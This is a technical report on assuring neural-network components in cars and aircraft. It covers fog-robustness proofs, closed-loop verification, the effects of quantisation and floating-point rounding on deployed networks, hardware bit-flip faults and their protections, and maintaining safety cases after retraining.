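A common model relates t to visibility in real fog by t = 1 − 0.05^(d/V), where d is the distance to the sign and V is the visibility, the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. At 48 metres, the car's stopping distance under gentle braking, t = 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 207 metres. If the operational design domain allows driving with a visibility of 100 metres, t at 48 metres can be 0.76, which the proof does not cover.

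SR1 is stricter still, because it covers signs up to 80 metres away. At that distance, level 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 346 metres. The makers can improve the detector until the proof covers thicker fog, or forbid the car to drive itself when visibility is below about 350 metres. They also need evidence that the blend resembles real fog, which can scatter headlight beams and wet the lens.

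Each proof still concerns one photograph. To make a claim about signs in general, the engineers can choose signs at random, treat each proof as one passed test and apply the zero-failure rule.

### From a proof to a safe system

Most published proofs about images use a simpler region than one representing fog. They use a ball containing every image whose pixels each differ from the original by no more than a fixed amount. In the contest's photograph benchmarks, each pixel can typically change by at most one to eight brightness levels out of 255. Moving a sign sideways by one pixel can turn a dark pixel at its edge white, which is far more than these balls allow, so a proof about one video frame usually doesn't cover the next.

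Making the ball larger doesn't solve this. Fog at level 0.5 turns a black pixel mid-grey, a change of half the brightness range. A ball of that radius around any image contains a uniformly mid-grey image. The balls around a stop sign and a give-way sign would both contain that image, and no network could classify it as both.

The fog model avoids the problem because a single number controls how all the pixels change. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) likewise argues that the usual proofs miss coordinated changes, such as those a filter produces. Galibert and colleagues distinguish changes to pixels from changes to the domain, an object, the scene or the whole scenario, and suggest linking these levels to the operational design domain.

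Verifiers can already handle some changes with a physical or visual meaning. One contest benchmark uses a second network to generate sheared versions of handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 cases. Another benchmark covers camera movements, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second. A proof about a meaningful change can therefore apply to only a very small range of that change.

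The hardest objection to answer is that some requirements have no formal definition. Nobody can write a formula that separates images of pedestrians from all other images, which is why engineers train a network to do it. A robustness property avoids this problem by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled and requiring the network to give the same label throughout a region around it. The property therefore does not cover photographs that nobody labelled, and a useless network can satisfy it. For example, a detector that always answers "hand" passes every robustness test on photographs of hands, however large the region.

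This objection applies less to control networks. Their inputs are often a few physical quantities, so engineers can state the requirement in numbers and check it over the whole operating range. The contest's safety certificates have two to six inputs, and the proofs cover every state within the set limits. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of 80 stability properties for a simulated quadrotor drone and disproved the other 12.

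Even so, a correct answer in each situation may not keep a system safe over time, because an aircraft can follow a series of individually reasonable advisories into a collision. A closed-loop proof therefore includes the aircraft's motion. Starting from a set of possible positions, the verifier repeatedly computes which advisories the network could give and where the aircraft could go next, and checks that no path ends in a collision. *NNV* (2020) describes a way to do this that tracks which command goes with which position. Without that link, the verifier would also include impossible combinations, such as the command for one position applied at another, and its bounds could grow with each step.

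In a 2022 closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu, cited by Zubair and colleagues, Bak and Tran concluded that the networks made from an early prototype were unsafe. The 139 proofs about individual advisories remain valid, but they don't establish that the aircraft will stay apart.

A closed-loop proof for a system with a camera also needs a model of the images the camera produces. In one contest benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and a second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The verifier therefore has to handle only four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and nine tools settled all 60 cases. Those cases check that the steering command stays close to a simpler formula, which engineers can then use to analyse the aircraft's motion. The proof covers only images that the second network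 can generate. If it never generates a wet taxiway reflecting the sun, the engineers need other evidence that the aircraft will steer correctly in those conditions.

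## Converting the trained network into deployed software

Engineers usually test and verify the trained model in the software they used to train it, but the deployed system, such as a car, runs a different file on a different processor. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report for the US aviation regulator, therefore calls for separate evidence about the trained model and its executable version. Converting the trained model into the executable version takes six steps.

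| Step | What changes numerically | Evidence that the claims survive |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing: turn the weights into constants and delete what only training needs | Nothing, if the tool works correctly | Identical outputs before and after |
| Format conversion: rewrite the network for another software library | Rounding in the last digits, if the new library adds numbers in another order | Comparison of all scores on the same inputs |
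| Pruning: delete weights or whole units | The deleted weights become zero | A bound on the change in the scores, or new tests and proofs |
| Quantisation: store weights, and often signals, in fewer bits | Nearly every value moves by up to half a rounding step, and signals outside the expected range are cut off | A bound on the change in the scores, or new tests and proofs |
| Compilation: translate the network into machine instructions | The order of sums and the points at which results are rounded | Tests of the compiled program |
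| Execution on an accelerator chip | The chip's own rounding, which may vary between runs | Repeated tests on the target hardware |

Engineers can calculate the direct effect of pruning. For example, deleting a weight of 0.02 that multiplies a signal of at most 5 shifts the unit's sum by at most 0.1. But they often train a pruned network further to recover its accuracy, which changes the remaining weights too and produces a new network. Some tools can bound the difference between a network and its pruned or quantised copy over a region of inputs. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that these tools assume both networks run in ideal arithmetic.

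Changes to the code around a network can reduce accuracy more than quantising the network does. In tests reported in *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) found that resizing and cropping the images differently lowered accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, while quantisation lowered it by 0.12.

### Exact and approximate replication

Exact replication means the deployed model gives the same outputs as the trained model, bit for bit, for every input, so all evidence about the outputs carries over and the engineers only have to show that the hardware is fast and reliable enough. Approximate replication means the deployed model's outputs stay within a stated tolerance of the trained model's, so the evidence carries over only where a change of that size cannot affect the result. EASA expects applicants to set the tolerance as a requirement and to send any optimisation that alters the network's behaviour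 back for verification with the trained model.

One approach is to quantise the network early. The engineers round the weights, treat the rounded network as the trained model, run all their tests and proofs on it, and require the deployed software to replicate it exactly.

To replicate a trained network exactly, engineers have to use the same weights and also fix the number format, the order of every sum and the rounding rule. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that file formats for exchanging networks, such as the common ONNX format, leave out many of these details.

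The same 8-bit image classifier can give different results on different processors. Shin ran one such classifier, with the same file and scaling factors, on several processors. Pairs of processors that shared the same integer routines chose the same class for all 1,000 test images, while pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. The 32-bit floating-point version gave the same class for every image on every pair measured. The integer sums are exact, but each routine then scales them back to 8 bits and may round differently. Shin tried restricting the scaling factors to powers of two, which should turn the scaling into a bit shift. For the pair that had agreed on 958 images, agreement fell to 919 or 869, depending on how the factors were rounded.

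A converter can also fail without reporting an error. When a Qualcomm chip ignored the scaling factors in Shin's file, the network still compiled and ran, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. A DEEPX chip rejected the same kind of file, which is much safer.

### The margin-transfer rule

Suppose that conversion moves no output score by more than t. At worst, the highest score falls by t and another score rises by t, so

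new margin ≥ old margin − 2t

Every decision with an old margin above 2t therefore stays the same, including the wrong ones. Only the remaining cases need fresh evidence.

Suppose the converter rounds only the hand detector's last layer to 8 bits. Each score is the sum of 100 signals, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights range from −1 to 1, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.0039. If the engineers have proved that no signal exceeds 1, a score changes by at most 100 × 0.0039 = 0.39, so t is 0.39 and 2t is 0.78. If 9,700 of 10,000 test images have a margin above 0.78, the old results for those images still hold. The engineers rerun the other 300 on the machine's own processor.

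Measuring t on a sample of images instead can underestimate the largest possible shift, because rounding errors mostly cancel on typical images. If the signals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a few thousand images might show no shift above about 0.04. But an image that activates only the units whose "hand" weights were rounded down would lower the "hand" score by about 0.1. With t set at 0.04, a margin of 0.09 would count as safe under the rule, yet rounding could reverse the decision on this image.

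Quantising a network's signals makes it riskier to rely on a sample of inputs. The converter typically chooses the range of each signal from a few hundred calibration images. If a signal's largest value on those images is 6, rounding normally causes an error of at most 0.012. If low sun later produces a signal of 9, the network may store it as 6, an error of 3. The deployed model can therefore differ most from the trained one in conditions missing from the calibration images.

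For this reason, t has to be an upper bound for every input in the operational design domain. Sampling supports a weaker claim. If 3,000 independent images from the operational profile all stay within t, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that at most about one image in 1,000 exceeds it. A proved bound, like the earlier one based on layer norms, can be much larger than any change that actually occurs. If t is so large that few decisions have a margin above 2t, the engineers have to repeat most of the verification anyway.

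### How often quantised networks disagree with their originals

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four widely used tools, following each tool's documented instructions. Rane then compared every decision by the converted networks with the original's, using 7,854 images for the image classifiers. The last column compares two 8-bit versions that differ only in the 256 images used to calibrate them.

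| Network and conversion | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Disagreement between two calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, strict 32-bit, all tools | 0% | 0 | Not applicable |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit, LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | 1.60% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | 3.44% |
| DeiT, 8-bit, LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 | 4.16% |
| EfficientNet, 8-bit, LiteRT | 17.44% | −9.60 | 12.29% |
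| EfficientNet, 8-bit, TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 | 93.54% |

An accuracy test would catch the EfficientNet failures, but not the changes in the ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50. That version changed about 320 decisions, but its accuracy barely changed because it corrected 102 errors and introduced 114 new ones. The remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Default settings can also change decisions in a nominally 32-bit conversion. TensorRT's default build allows a shorter number format in some calculations, and it changed nine decisions of a fourth image network, MobileNetV3.

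Where quantisation preserved accuracy, most of the decisions it changed had small margins, as the transfer rule would suggest. In DeiT, 84% of the changes occurred in the 10% of images with the smallest margins. Quantisation also reversed confident decisions where it severely reduced accuracy.

Rane used this pattern to build a check that needs only 200 images, chosen before conversion as those with the smallest margins in a separate pool of 2,000. In each of the 40 converted image networks that had changed 0.5% or more of the main test decisions, the decision on at least one of these images also changed. None changed in the strict 32-bit conversions. A random set of 200 images missed 5% of the altered networks. The check is good at detecting that a conversion has changed something, but it doesn't give a value for t, and it can miss a fault that appears only in a condition absent from the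 pool.

Disagreement between the original and quantised networks also suggests that an input is hard to classify. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) reports that ResNet-50 was right in 30% of cases where its outputs before and after quantisation had low similarity, and in 71% of the others. Three other image networks showed similar gaps. The low-margin cases that the transfer rule does not cover may therefore include many of the network's existing mistakes.

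### The quantised stop-sign detector

In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues assume that the engineers train the detector in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The car's computer runs the detector in TensorFlow Lite (since renamed LiteRT), a lighter library that rounds the weights. The engineers have to show, by repeating the verification tests, that the detector still meets SR1 to SR3.

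A similar mAP before and after conversion would be weak evidence that the two versions behave alike. The makers tolerate one missed sign in 200, or 0.5%, while LiteRT changed 2.42% of ResNet-50's decisions with little loss of accuracy. That figure comes from classifying objects, often between similar classes, so it doesn't predict the detector's miss rate, but it is a good reason for the engineers to compare the two versions sign by sign. They should also repeat the fog tests, because the fog limit of 0.5 was measured on the trained model.

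The engineers have to adapt the transfer rule for a detector. The car accepts a box if its confidence is at least 0.6, and conversion doesn't change this threshold, so a margin of t is enough. If t is 0.02, the car will still accept every box that scored above 0.62 and reject every box that scored below 0.58. For SR3, the engineers add the position errors. If the trained model places signs within 1.0 metre and conversion moves them by at most 0.1 metres, the total of 1.1 metres is within the 1.2 metre limit. However, detectors usually draw several overlapping boxes around a sign and keep the one with the highest confidence. If two boxes have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can make the detector switch to the other one, and the position jumps. The engineers have to apply the 2t rule to that choice too.

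A team also can't rely on another team's success with "8-bit quantisation". When Shin quantised only the image-processing front end of an object detector, its mAP fell by 37%. DEEPX's tool quantised slightly more of the same network, and the mAP didn't fall. Shin attributes the difference to calibration. The tool that produced the 37% drop set each signal's range by the largest value observed, so one outlier made the rounding coarse for all the other values.

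### Proofs in ideal arithmetic

A network's scores can depend on the order in which the processor adds the products of weights and inputs, because the processor rounds intermediate sums. For example, a 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent 16,777,217, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Compilers and accelerators change the order of additions to save time, so they can change the scores.

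Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact numbers, so a proof can fail to hold for the running program, which rounds them. Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They darkened images until a verifier could only just prove the network robust, then searched the verified region for an image that the program misclassified. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts across five implementations of the same network. The implementation using Winograd, a fast convolution method, was the most vulnerable, with 32 successes in 64 attempts.

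Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different computers. They added a unit that computes a sum like the one above and makes the network give wrong answers if the result is unexpected. One such network read 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another scored 98.11% when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.11% when it handled them one at a time. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected the dependence on precision.

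These networks were sabotaged, and rounding is much less dangerous in ordinary ones. Murray found false proofs for three normally trained networks, but only for image changes smaller than a thousandth of one brightness level. A search found none at the sizes of change that engineers normally verify. A car maker that buys its detector from a supplier has more reason to worry, because proofs that assume ideal arithmetic cannot rule out this kind of sabotage. Testing the detector as the car will run it, one frame at a time if that is how the car processes them, would expose the second network above.

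### Remedies and what they cost

**Sound floating-point verification** includes the rounding errors in the proof. Murray's method accepts a decision only if

margin > L × ε + E

ε is the size of the permitted change to the input, L is an upper bound on how fast the margin can change in ideal arithmetic, and E is an upper bound on the effect of rounding anywhere in the region. E has the same role as 2t in the transfer rule. The check takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop, but it proves less. For handwritten digits, the share of test images that were classified correctly and proved robust fell only from 95.4% to 95.2%. For small colour photographs it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, and measuring the rounding errors in a more precise run raised it to 27.5%. With 16-bit numbers, the method could not prove any image robust. Murray tested only fully connected networks, and the program that runs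 the check has not been formally verified.

Engineers can also verify the network's program code directly, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 such tasks, ranging from single functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned a correct result on 11% of the tasks and an incorrect one on 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

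Integer-only networks avoid floating-point rounding. Jia and Rinard describe a related scheme in which all signals are multiples of one number and all weights are multiples of another, so every exact sum is a multiple of the product of those two numbers. If the accumulated error is less than half that product, rounding to the nearest multiple removes it. However, the scheme uses coarser numbers, which can reduce accuracy. According to Shin's results, 8-bit networks also require the verifier and the processor to round in the same way when they scale the sums back.

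**Predictable code generation** produces simple program code with a fixed order of operations and a fixed number format. Szász and colleagues explain that a verifier can give valid bounds for such a program if it follows the same order, precision and rounding. Ordinary software assurance can then cover the code. The code runs more slowly because it can't use parallel sums whose order varies, and it can use fast methods such as Winograd only if the verifier models them too. *TAO* (2025) also notes that libraries designed for reproducible results reduce performance considerably and take considerable engineering work. Graphics processors are a particular problem in aviation, where EASA says that existing hardware guidance does not cover features such as non-deterministic pipelining. A new compiler version or setting can change the order of operations, so the top claim in the safety case should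 also name the compiler version and settings.

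## Hardware faults in stored parameters

A fingerprint check at start-up shows that the car has loaded the parameter file the engineers tested, but a stored bit can still change while the car is moving.

### How a stored bit changes

A memory cell holds its bit as a small electric charge or as the state of a few transistors. A neutron from cosmic radiation or an alpha particle from radioactive traces in the chip's materials can flip the bit. Engineers call this a soft error, because the cell still works and will store the next value correctly. One fast neutron can flip several neighbouring cells at once, according to ASM International. Errors become more likely as the chip ages or when its supply voltage is lowered to save energy. In dense memory, repeatedly accessing one row of cells can disturb the rows beside it.

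A corrupted weight lasts longer than a corrupted signal. The processor overwrites the signals with every new image but usually loads the weights only once, so an error in a weight affects every image until the weight is restored.

The position of the bit decides how much the weight changes. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 fraction bits that set its exact value. These are the effects of single flips on a weight of 0.5:

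| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

Nearly all weights have a magnitude below 2, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 makes a weight enormous. If the weight's magnitude was between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or an invalid number.

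Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) explain in *SANAI* that flipping bit j of an 8-bit integer weight changes its value by only 2ʲ steps. The worst flip therefore changes the weight by half its range. If the weights range from −1 to 1, such a flip turns 0.5 into about −0.5.

### What flipped bits do to a network

Engineers measure the effect by fault injection, in which they flip bits deliberately and compare the network's answers before and after. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known result, from 2019, in which researchers chose the most harmful bits and cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of 93 million. That is a worst case, whereas a calculation about random faults needs the effect of a random flip.

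Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how often a single bit flip in a weight causes a misclassification in three image classifiers with 32-bit weights. They flipped one random bit of one random weight for each image, 100,000 times per network. ResNet-50 then misclassified 1.8% of the images it had classified correctly without the fault, AlexNet 2.2% and VGG-16 2.4%. Flips in the highest exponent bit caused more than 99% of these errors.

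These percentages may understate the share of flips that matter, because each flip was tested on only one image, while a corrupted weight in a car is used on thousands. One random flip in 32 (3.1%) hits the highest exponent bit, so the share of flips that eventually cause an error could be closer to 3.1% than to 1.8%.

In a second experiment with traffic-camera images, Geissler and colleagues counted an error as critical if the network mistook a road user for something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian for a car. Fewer than 41% of the errors from corrupted weights were critical. Applying that share to the 1.8% would give about 0.7%, although the two figures come from different sets of images.

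*Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) examines a 31-million-parameter network that labels every pixel of a road scene. A bit flip changed the labels of 4.21% of the pixels on average, but the damage was very uneven. The most sensitive parameters were scaling factors with values near 1, which a single flip can turn into an invalid number.

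A wrong answer on one image may not make a car crash, because later images and the driving software can correct it. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whole drives of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a simulator. They flipped two bits in its network during each drive. They used each method of choosing the bits in 400 one-minute drives, covering a curve, a slowing car, a stopped car and a car cutting in.

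Random bit flips caused no collisions. When a search program chose the two bits and the moment to flip them, 24.5% of the drives ended in a forward collision and 61% in a side collision. The harmful flips were mostly in sign and exponent bits.

The random-flip result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The random method flipped only sign bits, so it never tested the highest exponent bit, where flips caused nearly all the errors in the image classifiers. By the zero-failure rule, 400 drives without a collision support only an upper limit of about 0.75% on the collision rate. The network also has more than 53 billion possible pairs of flips, so random testing provides little evidence about the rarest and worst of them.

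### How much protection a network needs

*Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* gives a simple formula for the rate of harmful faults: the 2021 paper multiplies the size of the memory by its raw fault rate and by the share of faults that corrupt the output. Take a network of 25 million 32-bit parameters, about the size of ResNet-50, and assume 100 faults per billion hours in each megabit, of which 1% are dangerous:

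1. The parameters occupy 25 million × 32 bits = 800 megabits.
2. The memory suffers 800 × 100 = 80,000 faults per billion hours, or one every 12,500 hours.
3. Of these, 80,000 × 1% = 800 are dangerous.
4. If the safety case allows 10 dangerous failures per billion hours, the protections must catch 1 − 10/800 = 98.75% of the dangerous faults.

A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would suffer about 320 dangerous faults a year without protection, and four with it.

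The budget of 10 matches the target in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives limits of 10 random hardware failures per billion hours for ASIL D, the highest level, and 100 for ASIL B and C. The trade magazine In Compliance lists no requirement for ASIL A. According to the chip maker Infineon, meeting the limit is one of two permitted ways to show that the remaining risk is low enough. The standard sets separate targets for how well the design handles single faults and hidden ones, such as a broken error detector that nobody notices until it is needed.

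However, the limit of 10 failures per billion hours covers all the hardware whose failure could cause the same hazard, including the camera, the processor and the brake electronics, so the network's memory can use only part of it. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) allocates the limit in proportion to chip area. It puts the accelerator at 12% to 27% of a driving computer's chip. That share would allow the accelerator 1.2 to 2.7 failures per billion hours, but the limits stated in the paper are ten times stricter. If the memory in the example is allowed 1 of the 10 failures, the required coverage rises from 98.75% to 99.875%.

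The assumed fault rate is too high for modern memory. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* gives rates for static memory (SRAM), the fast kind built into processors, in several generations of AMD's programmable chips. The rates are for New York City and would be higher at altitude. The last column uses the same budget of 10 and dangerous share of 1%.

| Memory | Faults per billion hours per megabit | Coverage needed for 800 megabits |
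|---|---|---|
| Block memory, 65 nm chips | 692 | 99.8% |
| Assumed rate | 100 | 98.75% |
| Block memory, 16 nm and 7 nm chips | 15 | 91.7% |
| UltraRAM, 7 nm chips | 2 | 37.5% |

A network this large usually sits in dynamic memory (DRAM) on separate chips, where faults are much rarer. *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) uses rates that add up to about 409 faults per billion hours for an 8-gigabit chip, or 0.05 per megabit, which is a two-thousandth of the assumed rate. For server memory, *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports 72 faults per billion hours per chip from one manufacturer and 96 from another. Even if one of the worse chips held the entire network and every fault in it were dangerous, coverage of 89.6% would meet the budget of 10.

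Engineers have to check whether a published rate counts errors or faults. *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, an older field study from Google, reports 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours per megabit. But one broken cell can produce an error every time the computer reads it, so this figure is not a rate of new faults.

### What the protections catch

**Error-correcting memory** stores extra check bits with each block of data. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, using 12.5% more storage. It corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. Larger errors can produce the same check result as a single flip, causing the code to "correct" the wrong bit. Buch (2023), in *Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety*, calculates that the code detects only 71.48% of arbitrary multi-bit errors.

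Buch, an engineer at the memory maker Micron, attributes about 30% of the fault rate of one automotive memory chip to multi-bit and addressing errors. If the code missed 28.52% of these, it would miss about 8.6% of all faults, for a coverage of 91.4%. Buch also cites a field study in which half the faults affected several bits, but Beigi and colleagues have since corrected that study's figure to about 23%.

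Coverage of the *dangerous* faults could be much lower. If 1% of single-bit faults and all multi-bit faults were dangerous, the code would catch only 72% of the dangerous ones. Coverage of addressing errors may be lower still, because an intact block read from the wrong address can pass the check.

Stronger codes don't necessarily take more space. Buch calculates that a code with 16 check bits for every 256 data bits adds only 6.25% to storage and detects 99.58% of multi-bit errors. In an analysis by Beigi and colleagues, Chipkill, a server memory scheme that can correct the failure of a whole chip, left no uncorrectable faults, while the common code left 17 to 23 per chip per billion hours.

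**Checksums with reload** detect errors without correcting them. While the car is driving, a program repeats the start-up fingerprint check using a shorter code, called a checksum, and loads a clean copy of the weights if the code has changed. A checksum of e bits misses about one random corruption in 2ᵉ, so a 32-bit checksum misses about one in four billion. The main overhead is reading the weights, which takes about 10 milliseconds for the example's 100 megabytes at 10 gigabytes per second.

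The checks have to run far more often than once a minute, because in the driver-assistance study, flips that steered the car to the right put it in a hazardous position after an average of 1.3 seconds. Reloading the weights can't repair a broken memory cell. Beigi and colleagues classed 17% to 25% of the faults as potentially permanent and another 44% to 47% as intermittent. After such a fault, the system has to move the weights to another part of the memory or stop using the network.

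Rahaman and colleagues' SANAI method stores check bits in the least important bits of the weights. It needs no extra memory, and its checking circuit adds 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator. Image classifiers stayed within about one percentage point of their normal accuracy with up to 12% of the bits flipped, but the experiments assumed no errors in the layers that hold most of the check bits. Storing check bits in the weights also changes the weights slightly, so engineers have to run their tests and proofs on the altered network.

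**Range limits** detect the effects of a bit flip rather than the flip itself. Engineers record the largest signal in each layer on a large set of normal images. If a signal later exceeds its limit, the system raises an alarm or replaces the signal. In experiments by Geissler and colleagues, the limits detected between 98.9% and 99.7% of the flips that caused wrong answers. Setting these signals to zero reduced the number of wrong answers by a factor of more than 50, without retraining.

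At the assumed fault rate, the 1.8% share measured for ResNet-50 would mean 1,440 dangerous faults per billion hours, so meeting the budget of 10 requires 99.3% coverage. The range limits achieved 99.7%, with an uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points, which is only just enough. The limits work because a flip in the highest exponent bit produces very large signals. In an 8-bit network, a corrupted weight stays within its normal range, so the signals may also stay within theirs. Unusual light could also push a fault-free network's signals past limits that the engineers set using ordinary images.

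BARE-AI, a monitor by Rahaman and colleagues, checks for subtler changes, such as an unusual proportion of zeros among a layer's signals. It detected up to 98% of the attacks on image networks, added less than 4% to the chip's area and slowed the network by about 10%. A 98% detection rate would not by itself reach the 98.75% in the example.

**Training for tolerance** reduces the share of dangerous bits. With Pranto and colleagues' method, networks had 20% to 50% fewer bits whose flip destroys nearly all of their accuracy. At best, this would cut the example's 800 dangerous faults to 400, which still requires 97.5% coverage from other measures. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues instead used units whose output stays between 0 and 1. The average damage from a flip fell from 4.21% to 2.30% of pixels, but the network needed five times as many passes through the training data and its main accuracy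 score fell by 2.7 points.

**Selective duplication** copies only the most sensitive parts and compares the results. Tyagi and colleagues injected more than two million faults per application into a detailed simulation of a commercial accelerator. The accelerator failed to meet their ASIL D limit in every configuration. Duplicating all of it would more than double its area. They met the limit with as little as 38% more area by duplicating only the blocks that decode the weights and direct the flow of data, and using sturdier storage cells elsewhere. These measures protect the weights only after they leave the memory, because the researchers assume that the memory has its own error correction.

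Applying the same idea to stored 32-bit weights could mean keeping a second copy of each weight's highest exponent bit, which would take only 3.1% more storage. If every weight is smaller than 2 in magnitude, the copy is unnecessary because the processor can set this bit to 0 each time it reads a weight.

### Measuring the dangerous share

The least certain number in the calculation is the 1%. With 80,000 faults per billion hours and a budget of 10, the required coverage changes as follows:

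| Dangerous share of faults | Dangerous faults per billion hours | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 87.5% |
| 1% | 800 | 98.75% |
| 1.8% | 1,440 | 99.3% |
| 3.1% | 2,500 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 99.9% |

Measurements of the damage from bit flips apply only to the set of parameters tested. When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues pruned their network, the average damage from a flip rose from 4.21% to 6.16% of the pixels, because fewer spare parameters remained to compensate. But pruning also cut the network from 31 million parameters to 320,000, leaving far fewer bits that could flip, so the total damage should be much lower. Rounding the pruned weights to 8 bits then reduced the average damage per flip to 0.76%.

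Retraining can change the share of bit flips that are dangerous without changing the memory or the test accuracy. If the share rises from 1% to 2%, protections with 98.75% coverage let through 20 dangerous faults per billion hours, twice the budget. Engineers can measure the new share fairly easily, since testing 10,000 random flips is enough to estimate a share near 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. They have to test each flip on images from across the operational design domain, because a corrupted weight may matter only in some conditions, such as when a sign is in fog. They also have to measure the coverage again if it depends on the network's signals, as it does for range limits.

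## Updates and retraining: what carries over to the new network

Suppose the car's makers retrain stop-sign detector 4.2 with more pictures of snowy signs and want to release the result as version 4.3. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) warn in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that retraining may invalidate the old safety case, because engineers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the training data will affect the network. They say current practice is to reassess the network fully and write a new safety case each time. This is cautious, but it is slow and costly, so it can delay an update that would fix a known fault.

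### Transfer assurance

Picardi and colleagues propose reassessing only the parts of the case that an update affects. They call this transfer assurance, after transfer learning, in which engineers keep some of a trained network's layers fixed and retrain the rest. It has three stages:

1. **Initial development.** The engineers build the network and its safety case with AMLAS. They then search the case for conditions that would invalidate the argument if they changed, and build monitors for them. For example, if the tests cover fog only up to a certain density, a moisture sensor can report when the air is wetter than that.
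2. **Change analysis.** A monitor raises an alert, or a developer asks for a change. People who understand the safety case judge what the change affects and write down how they decided. They may not need to retrain, since the makers could instead forbid the car to drive itself in thick fog. If they do retrain, they choose a training method that limits how much safety work they have to repeat.
3. **Redevelopment.** The engineers retrain the network, repeat the affected AMLAS activities, and update the safety case and the monitors. The system then returns to service until the next alert.

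Picardi and colleagues illustrate the stages with short examples but don't test them on a real system. They acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly reassessing a network that learns in increments. Freezing layers doesn't provide one, because retraining only the last layer of the hand detector can change both scores for every image, even though 102,500 of its 102,702 parameters stay the same. The engineers need to test the network again, though they may not need to recheck the old training labels.

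### Following a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give a general method for finding which parts of a GSN argument a change affects:

1. Notice that something has changed, for example through incident reports.
2. Find the elements of the diagram that the change calls into question and put a cross on them.
3. Follow the arrows to see what else is now in doubt.
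4. Decide on a repair, and check whether the repair itself damages another part of the argument.
5. Restore the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards.

If the crossed element is a piece of evidence, the claims that rest on it come into doubt. If it is a context or an assumption, everything beneath the point where it joins the diagram comes into doubt. These rules are deliberately pessimistic, so an engineer then examines each doubtful element and, ideally, records a reason for clearing any that the change doesn't affect.

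Kelly and McDermid's example is a nuclear reactor's trip system, which must respond within 5 seconds. A code analysis puts the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest in tests is 2.4 seconds. The engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. They cross out the analysis and the claim it supports, but the tests still support the 5-second claim. If the corrected tool gives 2.9 seconds, they change the claim based on the analysis and leave the 5-second claim alone. Kelly and McDermid compare the gap between 2.9 and 5 seconds to a car's crumple zone, because it absorbs the change and protects the rest of the argument.

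The effects of retraining are harder to contain. If the top claim names the parameter file, as it should, a new file puts the whole diagram in doubt. Engineers can then use the method to find what to examine, but they have to work out for themselves which evidence still applies.

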